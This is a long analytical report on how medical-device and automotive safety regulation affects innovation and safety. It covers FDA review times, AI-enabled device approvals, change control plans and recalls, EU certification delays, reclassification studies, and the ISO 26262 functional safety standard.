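| Guidance on | Fall in approval time |
|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 6.6 months |
| Stents for blood vessels | 5.5 months |
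| Catheter ablation devices | 4.9 months |
| Heart valves | 2.8 months |

The 40% estimate is probably somewhat higher than the time guidance actually saves. The FDA tends to write guidance after it has handled several applications, and by then its reviewers would have become faster anyway. Guidance may also shift work from review to preparation, because a company that knows which tests the FDA expects will run them before applying. Stern measures time from the application, so the estimate would include the shorter review but not the longer preparation. Even so, guidance saves time when it keeps a company from running the wrong test, learning of the mistake months later and starting again.

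The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* cites Stern as finding that the delay uses up 16 to 21% of the period in which a pioneer has the market to itself. Small firms can least afford the delay. In the 2014 version, the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Some of the firms short of money may lack the engineers to invent a new category, so the FDA may not be responsible for the whole gap.

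### Unclear rules and strict rules

Stern's pioneers and followers both had to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so the extra 7.2 months are better explained by uncertainty about what the rule requires than by its strictness. In the earlier break-even calculation, clear guidance shortens the wait *w* without lowering the standard for the product. It might also reduce the added work *a*, since firms would stop running unnecessary tests.

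Strict requirements also cause delay, and for high-risk devices the delay is longer. In *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, Rising and Moscovitch (2015) studied 27 devices that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2013 after giving them priority because they addressed an unmet medical need. The main clinical trial took a median of three years. Guidance documents would not remove that delay unless they allowed shorter trials.

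But a trial produces information that doctors can use, whereas a pioneer's wait while the FDA decides what to require produces little. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated the value of that information by comparing the European and American markets. In their model, American testing rules were close to the best policy for society, and Europe would have gained from more testing. They wrote for the LSE that, for the heart stents they studied, the best trial length was at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old EU rules required. Part of the American lag behind Europe may therefore have been worthwhile, though they warn against applying the result to other devices without care. The next section covers whether stricter review also led to fewer recalls and injuries.

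Developers who have to meet the GDPR's vague Article 25 are in roughly the same position as Stern's pioneers, except that they never get confirmation that they have complied.

### How long the FDA takes over AI-enabled devices

Stern's data stop in 2007 and cover high-risk hardware. The most useful recent records come from the FDA's public list of devices that use AI. Most of these devices are either software that reads scans or scanners with such software built in. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The FDA authorised 335 devices in 2025, compared with 18 in 2016.

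*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from application to decision for 168 devices authorised in 2024. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* did the same for 952 devices from 1995 to 2024.

| Median days from application to decision | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
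|---|---|---|---|
| 952 devices, 1995 to 2024 | 134 | 264 | 349 |
| 168 devices, 2024 | 151 | 372 | none |

A typical AI device on the 510(k) route thus waits four to five months. This is calendar time, so it includes the time that companies take to answer questions. Decisions in 2024 took between 23 and 887 days. The lists contain only successful applications, and the records for 2024 were incomplete when Almarie and colleagues used them in May 2025. Alshahrani found 235 authorisations for that year in the October 2026 version of the list.

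In 2024 the median De Novo device waited 221 days (just over seven months) longer than the median 510(k) device, almost exactly the gap Stern found between pioneers and followers. The match may be a coincidence, because there were only nine De Novo devices and their makers had to prove more. Radiology still fits the pattern of shorter waits for devices with precedents. It has by far the most precedents, and its devices had a median wait of 146 days, significantly less than those in other specialties.

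Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants had opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more products by 510(k), about eight each. A company that waits a year for a De Novo grant therefore also lets rivals use the 510(k) route, which can take five months.

### Europe becomes the slower region

European certification slowed while AI software was getting through American review in months. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, report an average of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate under the Medical Device Regulation, and 17 to 19 months for laboratory tests under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. The firms Makower surveyed had reported 7 to 11 months under the old rules, counted from first contact rather than from application.

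The new figures come from a voluntary survey in 2024 by the trade association MedTech Europe, so they have some of the same weaknesses as Makower's. For a large company's technical file, the median was 6 months before the review started, 13.7 months for the review and about 4 months to issue the certificate. These add up to nearly 24 months, more than the survey's own total. Medians of separate stages needn't add up to the average of the whole, but Azamatov and colleagues treat 19 to 22 months as a lower bound for such companies. Some applications are also for older devices that can stay on sale during the assessment, so the wait doesn't delay a launch.

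Roughly two-fifths of those 24 months was spent waiting, either for the assessment to begin or for the certificate after the assessor had recommended approval. A shortage of notified bodies has created long queues, as the earlier queue arithmetic would predict. Stricter evidence rules do not by themselves explain the four months between a finished assessment and a certificate. Small companies waited less time for the review to start, about 3 months, but their reviews took slightly longer. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction between technical and procedural uncertainty to software, and adds that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep start-ups out of the market.

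In a survey by BCG, which had measured the 43-month American lag, 89% of device companies said they would respond by seeking American approval first from now on, reversing the old order. Stated preferences are weaker evidence than launch dates, but the survey came soon after the rules changed.

The EU is now trying to shorten the procedure without much reducing the evidence required. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed statutory time limits and a priority route for breakthrough devices and those for rare conditions. In May 2026 it published Regulation 2026/977, which applies from 25 February 2027, sets a maximum length for each phase of an assessment and limits how often the time count may be paused. From 2028 notified bodies must also publish their median times and the share of work they finish within the limits. These will be the first figures that don't depend on manufacturers'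 replies. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's extra duties for AI-enabled devices to August 2028.

### Agreeing updates in advance

A software maker, unlike a heart valve maker, may want to retrain its product every few months. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k) or, for a high-risk device, a supplement to its approval. The firm could then spend much of the product's life waiting for review, while hospitals kept using the older, worse version.

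Once the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan, a device maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The maker submits the plan with its original application, setting out the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists changes a plan can cover, including new types of input, such as images from another scanner, a retrained model, and small adjustments to the intended use. A plan does not let a device learn freely on its own or take on a new purpose.

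The developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have already retrained it under a plan that the FDA authorised with the original De Novo grant. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to reach the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the old one, and that the developers had to confirm it was no worse for particular groups of patients. They tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training.

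If a maker updates its software once a year for four years and each update waits 151 days for clearance, the waits add up to almost 20 months. A plan would remove these waits, but the maker would have to do extra work on the first application and would still have to do the testing. Many firms would save less time, because minor changes need no new application and the FDA has a shorter 510(k) for changes to a maker's own device, which it aims to decide within 30 days.

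That may be one reason why few companies have taken up the offer. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a later study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which also found that most makers did not use them and called this a missed opportunity. There is also no good evidence yet that the plans save time. In August 2024, when about three dozen devices had plans, Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* noted that outsiders could hardly tell whether the scheme was working. Finding out would require comparing how soon updates reach hospitals with and without a plan, but an update made under a plan has no new application date to count from.

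Plans work best when the maker can say in advance what it will change and how it will tell whether the change is an improvement. That is harder for generative AI, where companies increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for how accurate such a grader must be. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate these graders but does not say what evidence would support an update that a grader picked. A company writing such a plan now would have to guess what the FDA will accept, much as Stern's pioneers did.

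## What happened to new devices and patient safety under stricter and lighter review

A long wait for permission to sell a device may be worthwhile if the review keeps harmful devices away from patients or shows doctors which devices work. The wait may also do more harm than the delay alone, because some companies never start developing a device that would face it. Review times don't measure either effect. Better evidence comes from cases where the FDA relaxed its requirements for some types of device but not for similar ones.

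### Devices that moved to a lower class

When experience has made the risks of a device type clearer, the FDA can move it to a lower risk class with lighter requirements. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses these reclassifications to measure how review affects innovation, competition and safety.

Some of the decisions replaced strict review with moderate review. On its own initiative, the FDA moved 12 device types from class III to class II, including soft contact lenses for daily wear, digital mammography systems and implants that fuse vertebrae. Their makers could then use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval, with its clinical studies. Other decisions, in 1996 and 1998, moved many lower-risk types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, which let their makers sell new models without applying first.

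The comparison is fair only if companies could not time their work to the decisions, and there is some evidence that they couldn't. The contact lens decision took about ten years, largely because the key data were in companies' confidential applications. For the 1996 changes, the FDA ranked device types by an internal score that drew on past deaths and injuries, and did not publish the exact cut-off. Rogers's main analysis also excludes the class III types whose makers had asked for the change. Patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, probably because firms tend to ask when they have something ready to sell.

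Rogers compared the reclassified types with three sets of controls. The first is types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period, so the agency evidently came to see them as suitable for reclassification too. The second is devices for similar conditions with similar risks. For example, daily-wear contact lenses are compared with extended-wear lenses, which stayed in class III. The third set, which Rogers prefers, matches each reclassified type with the two never-reclassified types whose figures over the previous five years were closest to its own. In the decade before reclassification, these matched controls followed much the same trends as the reclassified types.

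The table gives the results against the matched controls. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: estimated change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6* | 16.5 | +10.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 1.0 | +3.0* | no data | no data |
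| Companies submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42* | no data | no data |
| New companies filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4* | 7.5 | +5.4* |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

### More devices and more companies

After device types moved from class III to class II, patents rose by about 140% and new devices submitted to the FDA by about 315%. Estimates using the other control groups are as high as 337%. A company with no previous FDA submissions entered a typical device type about once every two years after the change, compared with about once every 14 years before it. Later patents were also cited more often, and investors valued them more highly.

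Companies that had spent the least time in FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. This fits the earlier point that compliance work is hardest for small firms, although Rogers found that size and FDA experience were separate advantages.

Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules applied, while patents rose gradually over several years. The immediate jump must have come largely from products that already existed, such as designs that firms had set aside because approval was too expensive, or devices already on sale in Europe. The size of the jump gives a rough idea of how many products strict review had kept off the American market, which average review times do not measure.

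The move from class II to class I had smaller effects. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. Total patents rose by about 62%, but this increase is not statistically significant against the matched controls. Rogers could not count new devices because most makers of class I devices submit nothing to the FDA. Rogers reports that prices for outpatient procedures that use the devices fell by 32%, but this estimate is on a logarithmic scale, so the actual fall is about 27%. The fall is only about 13% when medical coders, instead of an AI model, match the devices to procedures.

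### Injuries after the move to class II

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly when devices moved from class III to class II, but the detailed results are less reassuring. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, from a base of one every four years. This rise is statistically significant relative to the matched controls. Relative to the other two control groups, it is about as large but less precisely estimated. With an alternative estimation method, it is significant relative to all three.

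Rogers's cost-benefit calculation assumes about one extra death a year per reclassified device type, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to more than two extra. It values the extra deaths and hospitalisations at $10.9 million a year and the new patents at $32 million. Even if the calculation is right, it shows only that lighter review produced enough innovation to outweigh some harm, not that it did no harm.

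These figures are counts, and more makers and models probably meant more use. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to insurance claims, too few to calculate injuries per procedure. It is therefore unknown whether the risk per patient changed.

Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, reviewed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. Fiedler described the safety estimates for this group as noisy and mixed in direction, and questioned the value placed on the patents. Rogers counts 20% of their market value as a gain to society, assuming the rest is business taken from rivals, but does not subtract firms' research spending. Rogers's conclusion has also changed. In earlier conference slides, also titled *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers wrote that the move to class II "may decrease product safety".

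### Injuries after the move to class I

Adverse events fell when devices moved from class II to class I. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71% and deaths by 40 to 70%, though the estimate for deaths is less certain. In the earlier slides, the estimate was a 25% fall in severe events.

The estimated falls can exceed the starting figures because they are measured relative to other devices, for which reports rose. Reported hospitalisations, for example, started at 0.14 a year and had an estimated fall of 1.77. If both groups started at 0.1 reports a year, and reports then rose to 2.7 for the controls and 0.9 for the reclassified types, difference-in-differences would give a change of −1.8. That is a fall of two-thirds from the expected level of 2.7, even though reports for the reclassified devices rose ninefold.

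Fiedler traced this rise to the FDA's database of problem reports. The database began with reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, added distributors and volunteers in 1993, and added manufacturers in 1996, the year the FDA moved the first large batch of devices to class I. If makers of the control devices reported more diligently than makers of hospital beds, the beds would appear to have become safer. The similar trends in earlier years do little to rule this out, because both groups had almost no reports then and their trends would have looked alike regardless.

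Rogers has since answered much of Fiedler's objection, though not the problem of sparse early data. Serious events reported by anyone other than manufacturers also fell after the move, and the 1996 expansion did not affect those reports. For 15 device types that Rogers could link to insurance claims, serious events per procedure fell at least as clearly as the raw count.

Recalls of the reclassified types also fell relative to the controls, starting about seven years after the move, and eventually dropped by about half. This is weaker evidence because the FDA's recall data start in 2000, after the devices had moved, so Rogers cannot check whether the groups had similar recall rates beforehand.

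### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers's first explanation for why devices could become safer without checks before sale is that their makers faced more liability. In the early 1990s, American courts often treated FDA clearance as a defence against injured patients' claims under state law. Makers lost that defence when their devices moved from class II to class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Makers whose devices moved from class III to class II kept it, which would explain why those devices didn't improve in the same way.

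If this is right, Shavell's theory predicts that large firms should have improved most, because a firm with few assets can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Rogers found this pattern. Among the largest firms, the chance of filing at least one patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150%. Small firms responded less, and their serious adverse events fell by less.

A later change gives a more direct test. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further types from class II to class I. Most of them already lacked the legal defence, so liability hardly changed. Rogers found no significant change in deaths, hospitalisations or life-threatening events, and recalls barely changed for up to eight years. The number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years. For simple devices under current American law, these may be the more useful results.

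The liability explanation still has a weak point. In 1996, the year the first large batch of devices moved to class I, the Supreme Court weakened the defence for class II devices in general in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Any control devices that stayed in class II therefore also became easier to sue over, which makes it harder to attribute the difference between the groups to lawsuits.

Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to check the safety of the firms' devices. But lawsuits push a firm to make safer devices only if patients can trace an injury to a device, which is easier with a collapsing hospital bed than with a program that sometimes misses a tumour.

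### Why reclassifying early can raise risk

Rogers's second explanation is that review before sale adds less once people have experience with a type of device. When a technology is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so a review can reveal faults that the maker would not have thought to look for. After decades of use, doctors and engineers know the device's usual faults and can write standards to guard against them.

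To test this, Rogers dated each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and compared its age at reclassification with the change in safety afterwards. Safety was measured by the share of problem reports that involved serious harm, which is less affected by growing sales than a raw count. On the fitted line, this share rose for types younger than about 30 years when they moved from class III to class II, or younger than about 63 years when they moved from class II to class I, and fell for older ones.

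The slope for the move to class II implies that reclassifying a device type when it is 10 years old instead of 30 adds about ten percentage points to the serious share. Innovation also responded most when device types were reclassified young. Lighter review does the most for new products at the stage when it adds the most risk, so a regulator can't choose a date that gives both the largest gain in innovation and the smallest added risk.

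The cut-off ages are rough. The class III cut-off is based on 25 device types, including some whose makers had asked for the change. The class II cut-off is based on 293 types, but the slope for class II is not statistically significant at the 5% level. An AI model helped to date the device types, and its dates matched hand-checked ones only moderately well.

Rogers notes that more than 80% of class III device types are over 30 years old and a quarter of class II types are over 63, and sees many of them as candidates for lighter review. Fiedler doubts that results for the reclassified class III devices apply to those still in class III, because the two groups are very different. The FDA moved the types it judged safe enough, so an old device that remains in class III may be there for a good reason. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply only to established, lower-risk types within each class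 and provide little evidence about entirely new technologies.

### What American trials told doctors

The case for strict review is strongest for devices that are both risky and new. Grennan and Town studied the value of testing using monthly purchases of coronary stents by hospitals in the EU and the United States from 2004 to 2013. Coronary stents are small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The same stent often went on sale in Europe while its American trial was still running, so Grennan and Town could see what European doctors did as the results came in.

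European doctors had more stents to choose from than American doctors, but less published evidence about them. On average they could choose from 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, although these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Those that did reach the United States arrived ten months later than in Europe. Published trials existed for 85% of FDA-approved stents, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe, and the trials of approved stents had 4.7 times as many patients.

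Grennan and Town then compared how European hospitals used the two kinds of stent over time. If a stent was in an American trial, its use grew and became steadier, as would happen if doctors were learning how good it was. Use of the other stents did neither. Companies ran American trials on stents that seemed better from the start, but doctors were about equally uncertain about both kinds at launch, so they had as much to learn about the stents without trials. Grennan and Town found practically no sign that doctors learned from ordinary use alone, and attribute this to a lack of systematic data linking the stents used to patients' outcomes.

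Their model suggests that longer trials would have raised the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers in Europe by 5 to 8%. The best trial length was at least six months longer than EU rules required. This is much less than the 16 to 17 months they gave for the LSE.

Europe's lighter review looked better than it would have on its own, because European doctors used information that American rules had forced companies to produce. If the United States had adopted Europe's rules, doctors in both places would have known less. But not all trials need to take place before sale. If hospitals tracked patients well enough to learn as much from use as from trials, at no extra cost, total benefit could rise by as much as 19%.

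### Alerts and recalls by place of first approval

Grennan and Town measured how much doctors knew and did not measure harm to patients. The best-known comparison of safety records under the two systems is Hwang and colleagues' 2016 study in the *BMJ*. Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues* describes the sample as 309 new heart, orthopaedic and nerve devices that European bodies certified between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 206 were also approved in the United States, and 63% of those reached the European market first.

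Hwang and colleagues found that devices approved first in Europe were nearly three times as likely to have a safety alert or recall as those approved first in the United States, according to OrthoBuzz (2016), an orthopaedics blog. They also found published trial results for fewer than half of the devices they considered major innovations. A member of the team told TCTMD, in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, that European clinicians seemed, understandably, to wait for American results before recommending a device. This agrees with Grennan and Town's findings on stents.

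The threefold difference is large, but companies chose where to launch first. A firm with a complicated implant and little clinical evidence had good reason to start in Europe, where it could sell the device while gathering more evidence. That device might have needed a recall wherever it launched. The comparison therefore supports the view that lighter review let riskier products through, but it doesn't show how many recalls a stricter European review would have prevented.

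Poor records make it hard to get better evidence. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a review of earlier research, found only one study of recalls in Europe, which covered Britain from 2006 to 2010. Manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 to 757 a year, but official alerts stayed roughly level, so the rise in notices may reflect better reporting more than worse devices. The study's researchers asked manufacturers for data on 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, and only four manufacturers supplied it. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a notified body that treated clinical data as commercially sensitive because the manufacturer was its client.

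These comparisons all describe the EU before the stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in 2021. They support requiring more evidence for high-risk devices, but they can't show whether the current European rules, with their much longer waits, balance patient safety and speed better.

### Design controls and software faults

A review before sale checks one finished product. Design controls, the FDA's rules for the development process, are meant to prevent faults that such a review might miss. They are based on the idea that good manufacturing cannot fix a bad design. If the specification for an infusion pump is wrong, every pump built exactly to it will give the wrong dose. This is especially true of software, because copying a program seldom adds errors, so nearly all of its faults arise when people design, write or change it.

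Nobody appears to have measured whether design controls reduced those faults. The controls took effect in 1997 for all makers of class II and III devices at once, so there was no similar group without them for comparison. The FDA's recall data by device type start three years later, so they can't be used to compare recalls before and after the change. Companies may also have already been doing much of the work the controls required.

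Recall records show that design faults remain common. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices by recorded cause. Device design accounted for 14% and software design for 7%, so about a fifth of recalls came from the kind of mistake that design controls target. The share might have been higher without those controls, or about the same.

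All software causes, including faulty updates, accounted for 9% of these recalls. For AI-enabled devices the figure was 46%, or 75 of 162 recalls. The gap is partly inevitable, because a product made mostly of software has little else that can fail. AI-enabled devices had fewer recalls per device, about 18 per 100 compared with about 26 per 100 for the other devices, though most are newer and have had less time to fail. The recorded causes come mainly from the manufacturers, who were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls.

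### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Three studies have counted recalls of AI-enabled devices in the FDA's records, and their results seem to conflict. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls involving 60 devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalled devices, reusing data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

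| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls counted | Records up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | 162 | list of devices to March 2024 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 | November 2024 |
| Windecker and colleagues; Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | one per device | August 2024 |

The two studies appear to conflict mostly because they counted different things. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so four recalls of one scanner program count as four events, and one recall number covering three programs counts as three. Windecker and colleagues counted each recalled device once. The comparable totals are therefore 60 and 43 devices.

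The smaller remaining gap has several likely causes. Lee and colleagues used a list with 47 more devices and searched the recall database almost three months later. They also matched every device to that database, while Windecker and colleagues took recall details from the FDA's public information on each device. The two methods could easily treat related models or repeated recalls differently.

Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI-enabled devices came within a year of clearance, about twice the share they cite for all 510(k) devices. They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI. But many of the AI-enabled devices had been on sale for only a year or two, which left no time for late recalls, so the share of early recalls would look high even if the yearly risk were the same as for older devices. It is more useful to know that 3.4% of the AI-enabled devices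 had their first recall within a year and 8.2% within five years.

Both teams also asked whether devices without clinical evidence were recalled more often, and simple percentages suggest they were. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those whose summaries said there was none, and 7.2% of those whose summaries didn't mention one.

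The link between missing information on testing and recalls is less certain after adjustment for other differences between devices. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, with a range of 1.6 to 4.7. Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information on clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time, but their range runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so it includes no effect. They still reported an increased risk because they accepted an 80% probability that the rate was higher, a looser test than usual.

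Hardware may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Companies recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, such as a scanner, and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a product included hardware, and Lee and colleagues did not. If products with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, the larger estimate partly reflects hardware faults. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported after launch. If poor testing leads to such problems, which then lead to recalls, this adjustment hides some of the effect they were trying to measure.

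Neither result can be used to compare strict and light review, because 97% of the devices in the Windecker data went through the 510(k) route. None of the 22 devices that used the more demanding De Novo route had a recall, but at the average rate only about one would have, so this does not prove that the route is safer.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI-enabled devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but public companies may simply have more customers to notice faults and more staff to deal with them. The figures exclude faults that some makers fix through updates not labeled as recalls.

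Recalls also won't reveal software that works as intended but doesn't help patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices on the American market have no linked prospective study of patient outcomes. A program could read scans accurately for years without a recall and still not change anyone's treatment.

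## Functional safety standards in cars and their effect on development time and defects

ISO 26262, a process standard for developing the electronics and software in road vehicles, is the car industry's counterpart to the FDA's design controls. ISO, the international standards organisation, published it in 2011 for passenger cars, adapting a general standard for safety-related electronics called IEC 61508. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles, and ISO now plans to revise it. Companies have worked under the standard for about fifteen years, but its effect on launch dates and defects is still largely unknown.

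### From a hazard to a safety level

ISO 26262 is meant to prevent "unreasonable risk", which is risk that society would find unacceptable in the circumstances, so a system can comply with the standard and still carry some risk.

Before anyone writes code, the team describes the system it plans to build and lists the ways a malfunction could endanger people. It pairs each hazard with driving situations in which the malfunction might occur, and gives each pair three ratings.

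| Rating | Question | Class 1 | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S1 to S3) | How badly could people be hurt? | Light and moderate injuries | Death, or injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure (E1 to E4) | How likely is the car to be in this situation? | Very low probability | High probability |
| Controllability (C1 to C3) | Could the driver or others avoid the harm? | Simply controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |

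Each scale also has a class 0, for cases where nobody would be hurt, the situation is barely conceivable, or anyone could cope. Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the system fails, so the team doesn't have to guess how likely a mistake is in software that doesn't exist yet.

The three ratings together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard sets out the levels in a table with 36 cells, which gives the same result as adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "QM", for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

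A malfunction that could kill someone (S3) can therefore end up with no special safety requirements if it could do so only in a very rare situation (E1) that drivers can normally control (C2), because the total is 6.

### Unintended braking as an example

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, applied this method for NHTSA to ordinary brakes with antilock, traction and stability control. They identified nine hazards and 201 driving situations, such as taking a sharp bend at high speed in heavy traffic.

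One hazard is that the car brakes when it shouldn't, for example on a fast, busy road. The car behind may hit it and people could die, so severity is S3. Drivers spend much of their time in traffic, so exposure is E4, a class for situations that can take up more than a tenth of driving time. The driver can do little about brakes that apply themselves, so controllability is C3. These add up to 10, and Becker and colleagues rated unintended braking as ASIL D.

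The safety goal that follows from this hazard is to prevent unintended deceleration in all operating conditions. Some manufacturers add a threshold, such as 0.2 g (a fifth of gravitational acceleration).

The team works backwards from the goal to possible causes of failure. The control unit might apply too much pressure because of a short circuit, corrupted software parameters, or a mistake in the logic that chooses between competing braking requests. Engineers can add a second processor to check the first, and a safe state that the system enters when it detects a fault. For these brakes, the safe state can be switching off the electronic functions, because the pedal still works the brakes hydraulically.

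Becker and colleagues produced eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements for a generic system that was not intended for sale. A carmaker would then have to break these down into technical requirements for specific hardware and software.

The ratings involve considerable judgement. For unintended acceleration on a fast road in heavy traffic, one analyst chose C2 and another chose C3, and they never agreed. A difference of one class usually changes the result by one ASIL, so two companies could develop the same function to different levels and both comply.

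### What each level demands of software

The software part of the first edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) covers safety requirements, architecture, coding and three stages of testing. For each stage, it lists methods and grades them for each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. A team can use a different method if it explains in writing why the substitute meets the requirement.

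The standard recommends more thorough test coverage at higher ASILs, which adds work. For example, software might be designed to brake if the radar detects an obstacle and the car is moving. At ASIL A, the standard highly recommends only that tests run every line of code, and one test with both conditions true may do that. From ASIL B upwards, it highly recommends testing both outcomes of each decision, which here means adding a test in which the car doesn't brake. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false and one with only the second false. Real control software contains many decisions, often with more than two conditions.

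### Why companies follow a voluntary standard

Suppliers follow ISO 26262 mainly because their customers' contracts require it. In Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), 52% of respondents who had to comply said a customer required it, 32% cited the market and 13% cited an internal rule. Perforce sells development tools to these companies, but it has no obvious reason to distort this answer.

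Contracts can also require a higher safety level than the hazard analysis would. A third of the respondents had to reach ASIL D, and Perforce explains that customers want components at that level so they can use them anywhere. A sensor that needs only ASIL B in one car may go through the ASIL D process because another car might need ASIL D.

Many carmakers also expect the same suppliers to achieve specific ratings under Automotive SPICE, a model for assessing how well a company runs its development (Falcini and Lami, *System and Software Testing in Automotive*). Hamann, Sauler and colleagues (2009) had already warned in *Application of ISO 26262 in Distributed Development ISO 26262 in Reality* that companies should avoid several assessments with comparable content. They also pointed out that the draft of ISO 26262 described a project that starts from scratch, while real development is spread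 across different sites and times.

The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to comply. After a crash, an injured person's lawyer can ask why a manufacturer ignored a practice that the rest of its industry follows, while a manufacturer that followed it has records to show that it took care. Shavell described this kind of ex post pressure, which here encourages companies to apply a standard before release. It is unclear how much of the compliance this pressure explains.

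Carmakers also have commercial reasons to do safety work. Altinger's *State of the Art Software Development in the Automotive Industry* cites a paper by an American dealers' association which found that Toyota's car prices dropped by 20% after its 2009 recall over unintended acceleration. A carmaker facing losses like that would probably do some of the safety work without ISO 26262.

### Hazards without a malfunction

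A car can also brake unnecessarily when every part works as designed, for example if its software mistakes a metal bridge for an obstacle. The danger to the driver behind is the same, but the cause is a limit of the design rather than a malfunction. ISO 26262 excludes such cases because it doesn't address a system's nominal performance.

ISO (2022) covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with hazards caused by an incomplete specification or inadequate system performance. This matters most for driver assistance, which has to interpret widely varying roads. Yet most respondents to Perforce's 2026 survey said ISO 21448 was not part of their development process, a reversal from the year before.

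ISO 26262 requires careful work on requirements, but only to deal with malfunctions. Research on software failures suggests that this gap is important. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for only 3% of the failures that came from developers' mistakes. Most problems came from misunderstanding what the software needed to do.

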